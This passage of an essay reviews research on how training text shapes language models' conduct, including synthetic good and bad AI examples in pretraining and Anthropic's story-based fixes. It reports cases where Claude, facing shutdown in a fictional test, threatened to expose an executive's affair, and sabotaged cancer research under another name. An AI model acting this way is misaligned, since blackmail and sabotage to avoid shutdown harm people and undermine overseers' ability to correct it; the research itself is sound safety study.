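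The more important test was whether this knowledge would carry over to other stories. Frazier and colleagues used plot ideas from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook for writers, and plot summaries of science fiction. Without further training, BERT was right about 74% of the *Plotto* sentences and 65% of the science fiction. Judging from the published scores, a program that always chose the more common label would have been right about 74% and 63% of the time, respectively. BERT had still learned something, because it found about half of the *Plotto* sentences with the rarer label, and it was right about half the time when it chose that label, compared with about a quarter for random guesses. Another model, XLNet, reached 73% on science fiction. With some labelled examples from the new stories, BERT's accuracy rose to 84% on *Plotto* and 87% on science fiction.

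The labels for these stories also measured whether conduct was expected, which is slightly different from whether it was good. The researchers asked online workers to consider whether a character's behaviour would be surprising in context. Persistence after a refusal is not surprising in a romance, so a worker could reasonably label it normal. A model trained on love stories needs to avoid this confusion between what people expect and what they approve of.

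People also made many of the moral choices before the training began. Frazier and colleagues left out older strips because social conventions had changed, and removing racist and misogynistic plots from *Plotto* cut its 1,462 entries to 900. They acknowledge that the remaining labels reflect American norms, and that anyone who swapped the labels could train a model to prefer bad behaviour. Their models also classified each sentence without the context of earlier events. Harrison's workshop slides, hosted by the University of Kentucky (2024), list "Black and White Morality" as a problem with extracting morals from comics. Most adult fiction has no character as consistently good as Gallant, and a jealous husband who is kind to his children would be hard to classify as either good or bad.

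### Adding good and bad examples of AI

Large language models have made it practical to write new training stories by the million. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used such stories to test whether models learn how to behave partly from what people write about AI. They worried that a model that reads mostly about treacherous machines might act like one when told that it is an AI.

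The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. They pretrained each on about 500 billion tokens, then trained it on 50 billion tokens of longer or better text, a stage called midtraining. Only the text about AI was meant to differ. The default model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second model, they used word lists to remove most discussion of AI, including evil computers from science fiction. This discarded 9.3% of the pretraining text. The third and fourth models were trained on all the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film summaries, which made up about 1% of the total. The third model's synthetic documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the fourth's described them behaving well.

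The test consisted of 4,174 dilemmas with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one dilemma, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the dilemmas, with around 2,800 good and 2,800 bad documents for each. The researchers wrote no documents about the other 1,503, to find out whether the effect would spread to them.

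The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives the result on the first group of questions after post-training, with an instruction to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training text | Covered questions | Held-out questions | Covered questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
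| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Good examples made by far the biggest difference, and the effect spread to the held-out questions, which is impressive for 1% of the text. It is less clear that ordinary writing about AI had made the default model misaligned. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the default model's 45% may partly reflect little preference either way. The researchers presented each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would also score 50%. Because the default base model had the strongest tendency to choose by position, some of the gap between 45% and 31% may have nothing to do with expectations about AI.

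Models trained on bad examples late in the process provide better evidence that those examples do harm. When Tice and colleagues added the bad documents only during midtraining, the base model chose the misaligned action 67% of the time. When they added them in a short extra stage at the very end, it did so 74% of the time. Both rates are far above the 50% expected by chance. On the held-out questions, the rates were 60% and 68%.

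### Why bad examples seemed to help

All four models went through the same post-training, and the model with good examples remained the best. Surprisingly, the model with bad examples started as the worst of the four but ended at 21%, well below the default model's 34%. On the held-out questions, it ended at 15%, compared with 31% for the default model.

Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may be able to target bad behaviour more easily if the model was exposed to it early. The experiment that added 4chan to a model's training text followed the same reasoning. If this is right, a developer who wants a companion chatbot to avoid possessiveness has another reason to keep possessive characters in the pretraining text.

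But exposure alone can't explain the improvement. The models that encountered the bad examples late had learned about bad behaviour too, yet after post-training they chose the misaligned action 42% and 43% of the time, worse than the default. The improvement in the other model also began before post-training. Its misalignment dropped sharply near the start of midtraining, although the proportion of bad documents had not changed, and the researchers found no error in their setup that would explain the drop. They also had the resources to train each model only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary if they repeated the process. Adding bad examples on purpose because of this result would be unwise.

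A comment in the forum post about Riedl and Harrison's paper proposed raising machines like children, with simple tales of good and evil first and morally complicated stories later. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, the bad examples did lasting harm only when they came late. No model received good examples first and bad ones afterwards, so the experiments don't refute the proposal, but they are a reason to end with the good examples. Adding good examples only in the final 1% of base training brought the post-trained model to 9%, the same as adding them throughout.

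Adding the good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points, but the losses were uneven. In the model that had good examples throughout, accuracy on questions about everyday physical tasks dropped from 66% to 55%. Tice and colleagues think the original text mixture was already tuned to do well on some of these tests, so any addition might have lowered the scores.

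Both kinds of fiction the researchers tried did far worse than the short documents about specific dilemmas. They used the fiction during midtraining, on models whose earlier text had little discussion of AI. One set consisted of public-domain books rewritten to include a virtuous AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The other had nearly 29,000 new stories about an admirable character identified only by a special symbol.

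Tice and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Most of the text in a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters, and a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from a story about rafting on the Mississippi to a decision about its own shutdown. The documents also resembled the test much more closely than the stories did. Length may be another reason. The rewritten books averaged about 170,000 tokens, but the models could process at most about 16,000 at once, so the books were split into pieces, many of which may have barely mentioned the companion.

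### Claude and the science-fiction villain

Anthropic had more success with stories. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix a fault in its Claude 4 models. In a fictional test, an AI with access to a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down, and that the man in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. Claude sometimes threatened to expose him.

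Kutasov and colleagues now think that post-training mostly left a gap that allowed such behaviour, rather than accidentally rewarding it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the test the model was acting on its own with software tools. In line with the role-play account, they believe that even this finished assistant treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI in such a story behaves.

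To test this, they changed the AI's name in a related scenario where the AI could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. So some of the model's good conduct seems to be tied to the Claude character and to weaken when it plays another. But it still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem.

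The test is weaker evidence about the effect of science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues say that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, but they did not train a version without it, so news reports and essays about dangerous AI could have had the same effect. The experiment by Tice and colleagues doesn't separate the two effects either, because their filter removed both fiction and non-fiction about AI.

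As a remedy, Kutasov and colleagues had a model write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories before a short stage of ordinary chat training. The model then misbehaved less in the tests, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

They also produced about 12,000 stories about an AI with good psychological habits. In these stories, the AI sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, and the narrator describes what it is thinking and feeling. Many are simply about a hard conversation with a user. Adding the stories to the earlier material reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. A large collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail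 rate from 65% to 19%.

In these stories, a narrator can explain why a character decides against revenge and what it is like to be tempted. Harrison and Riedl's plot graphs left out such explanations. Kutasov and colleagues think this psychological content matters, but they allow that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked. To find out, they would need to compare these stories with versions that keep the events but leave out the characters' inner lives. The drop to 19% also came from documents and stories together, so it doesn't measure the effect of fiction alone.

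It is hard to say why stories worked for Anthropic and failed for Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's models are much more capable, and the tests differed. Anthropic's stories also put an AI's decisions at the centre, whereas a steadfast companion on Huck's raft is a minor character. Whatever the reason, the result so far depends on the kind of story, so ordinary novels with nicer people in them can't be expected to have the same effect.

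### Demonstrations and reasons

Kutasov and colleagues had first tried the more obvious method of training Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios they generated to be much like the tests, with about 10,000 answers in which the AI declined to do anything unethical. Despite this similarity, the model's average rate of misconduct across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

Next they generated answers with an extra instruction to think carefully about the role of AI, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed that instruction before training. The AI behaved well in both the earlier and the new answers, but in the new ones it also tended to discuss its ethical obligations, whereas in the earlier ones it often just did the task. Training on the best of these sets reduced misconduct to about 3%.

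The researchers conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The comparison supports this, though imperfectly, because the instruction could have changed the content and tone of the answers as well as the amount of reasoning. Dataset size doesn't seem to explain the result, since the pattern was similar after they cut the datasets to the same size.

They got better results with conversations in which the user faces the dilemma. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid wonders whether to let software respond to attacks with less human approval. Claude explains what the engineer should consider and why they shouldn't decide alone. Training on 3 million tokens of advice like this reduced misconduct to about 1%, as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios did. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of its conduct.

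The quality of the advice mattered a lot. A model drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19%, barely below the original 22%. So including reasons in the training text isn't enough, and a developer who generated thousands of mediocre explanations might gain almost nothing.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the results for stories, because the fall from 65% to 19% is for blackmail alone, while the fall from 22% to 3% is an average over three tests. All the figures are Anthropic's measurements of its own models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that good scores on their tests do not rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't thought of, and they give Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. It was trained on scenarios resembling the tests and almost never blackmailed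 anyone in them, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

### From expectations of AI to expectations of people

Both studies changed a model's predictions about how an AI would behave, but neither measured its predictions about people, such as a jealous husband or a rejected suitor. We still don't know whether adding stories would correct those predictions.

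The results may not carry over, because an expectation about AI can make itself true. A model that predicts AI assistants will let people go will do so itself when it acts as an AI assistant. But if it predicts that jealous men will calm down after a frank conversation, that prediction doesn't change how they behave. The model is wrong about them, and a woman who follows its advice has to deal with the consequences.

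Tice and colleagues added about one token of synthetic text for every nine in the documents their filter had flagged as being about AI. Text about love, marriage and jealousy is much more common than text about AI, and it goes back centuries, so a developer would probably need far more new material to have a similar influence. People are also much more varied than "an AI assistant," a single role that a model can learn to play in a particular way.

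Tice and colleagues looked for wider effects by giving the base models a personality test, again addressing them as AI systems. The good examples lowered the scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy compared with the default, but hardly changed broad traits such as agreeableness and extraversion. If examples of good conduct in high-stakes dilemmas have so little effect on an AI's general character, they probably have even less on its beliefs about people, though this is an inference because nobody asked the models about people.

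The studies are more useful for the conduct of a companion chatbot, because a companion is an AI character. A developer could write stories in which a user says good night and the companion is tempted to prolong the conversation, thinks about what the user needs, and says good night. Anthropic's stories about boundaries and difficult conversations are already similar. The success of the advice conversations suggests that a model trained to explain to people why they shouldn't give in to the temptation to check a partner's phone might also become less possessive itself. That would be especially useful, because the same training would exercise the model's understanding of jealousy and improve its behaviour.

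The test with changed names is a reason for caution about companion apps, which give a model a new name and personality. Good conduct learned as Claude may not survive when the model plays a user's devoted boyfriend. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues found that a model trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe. It could describe the intended character better than it could adopt it. Stories about many different AI characters might help, but a developer would have to test the companion under its own name, in a long and intimate conversation.

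### A new romanticism

A developer adding better stories about people would naturally choose ones in which people behave well, such as a man who accepts a refusal, goes home and gets over it. These stories would leave the most harmful mistake in place, which is overestimating how often persistence works. In the invented example of romantic refusals used earlier, persistence succeeds 20% of the time in reality, but in 50 of the 70 written cases, or 71%.

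Adding 1,235 stories about men who leave to the 95 already in the text would reduce persistence to its true share of 5%. But it would still succeed in 71% of the cases where anyone tried it, because the men who leave never find out. To bring that figure down to 20%, the developer would have to add 180 stories about men who persist and remain unwelcome:

$$\frac{50}{50+20+180}=20\%$$

Those stories are unpleasant to read. They would include a woman who changes her phone number and a man who never understands why. A developer looking for admirable characters would probably not think to commission them, and a filter for harmful content might remove them.

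Idealised stories could also introduce a new error. Instead of treating jealousy as proof of love, as the old romanticism does, they might teach a model that everybody can name their feelings, respects a boundary once someone has explained it, and becomes kinder after an honest talk. Such a model would sound wise and humane. But if a woman asked it how to leave a man who checks her phone and loses his temper, it might suggest sitting down with him and telling him how she feels. That is good advice for some men and dangerous for others, and a model trained on stories about gentle people would be bad at telling which kind of man she was describing.

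There are signs that such a bias could develop. In one of its prompts for revising synthetic documents, Anthropic explains that some of the documents aim to teach Claude "a more positive prior about how the world operates." Anthropic also tells the model to avoid detailed claims about the outside world, and nothing suggests that it set out to idealise human relationships. But its published tests measure Claude's conduct and its knowledge of the constitution, so they wouldn't detect a model that had become too optimistic about people. Language models may also add cheerfulness of their own, as the GPT models did in Beguš's experiment, even if a developer asks for realistic love stories.

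One safeguard is to decide the outcomes before anyone writes the stories. If a survey found that one persistent suitor in five succeeded, the developer could request four failures for every success and check that the model had followed the instruction. Hardly anyone has collected the survey data this method needs, and it corrects only outcomes somebody thought to count. Still, it would be much better than asking for "healthy" relationships and hoping they turn out realistic.

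The good examples in the study by Tice and colleagues often show an AI considering the wrong action before rejecting it, which suggests another safeguard. A story can keep the insight into jealousy by fully explaining why a man wants to read his girlfriend's messages, and still have him put the phone down. But if every jealous man in the new stories puts the phone down, the model may come to predict that jealous men in general will do the same.

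Explicit reasons largely avoid this problem. "Don't read her messages, because she hasn't agreed to it and has a right to talk to her friends in private" is equally sound whether one man in ten reads them or nine in ten do. It sets a standard for how someone should act without implying that people usually meet it. A developer could therefore use reasons to shape the model's conduct, and teach it what to expect of people through surveys and through stories with realistic outcomes.

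Reasons can still contain mistakes. The advice might include the claim that reading the messages will only make him more jealous, which needs evidence like any other claim about cause and effect. Reasons also depend on norms that people dispute, such as how much privacy a husband and wife owe each other. *Goofus & Gallant* settled such questions with the manners of an American children's magazine, and Anthropic settles them with a constitution it wrote. A written reason at least makes the norm much easier to find and argue with than when it is spread across 12,000 stories.
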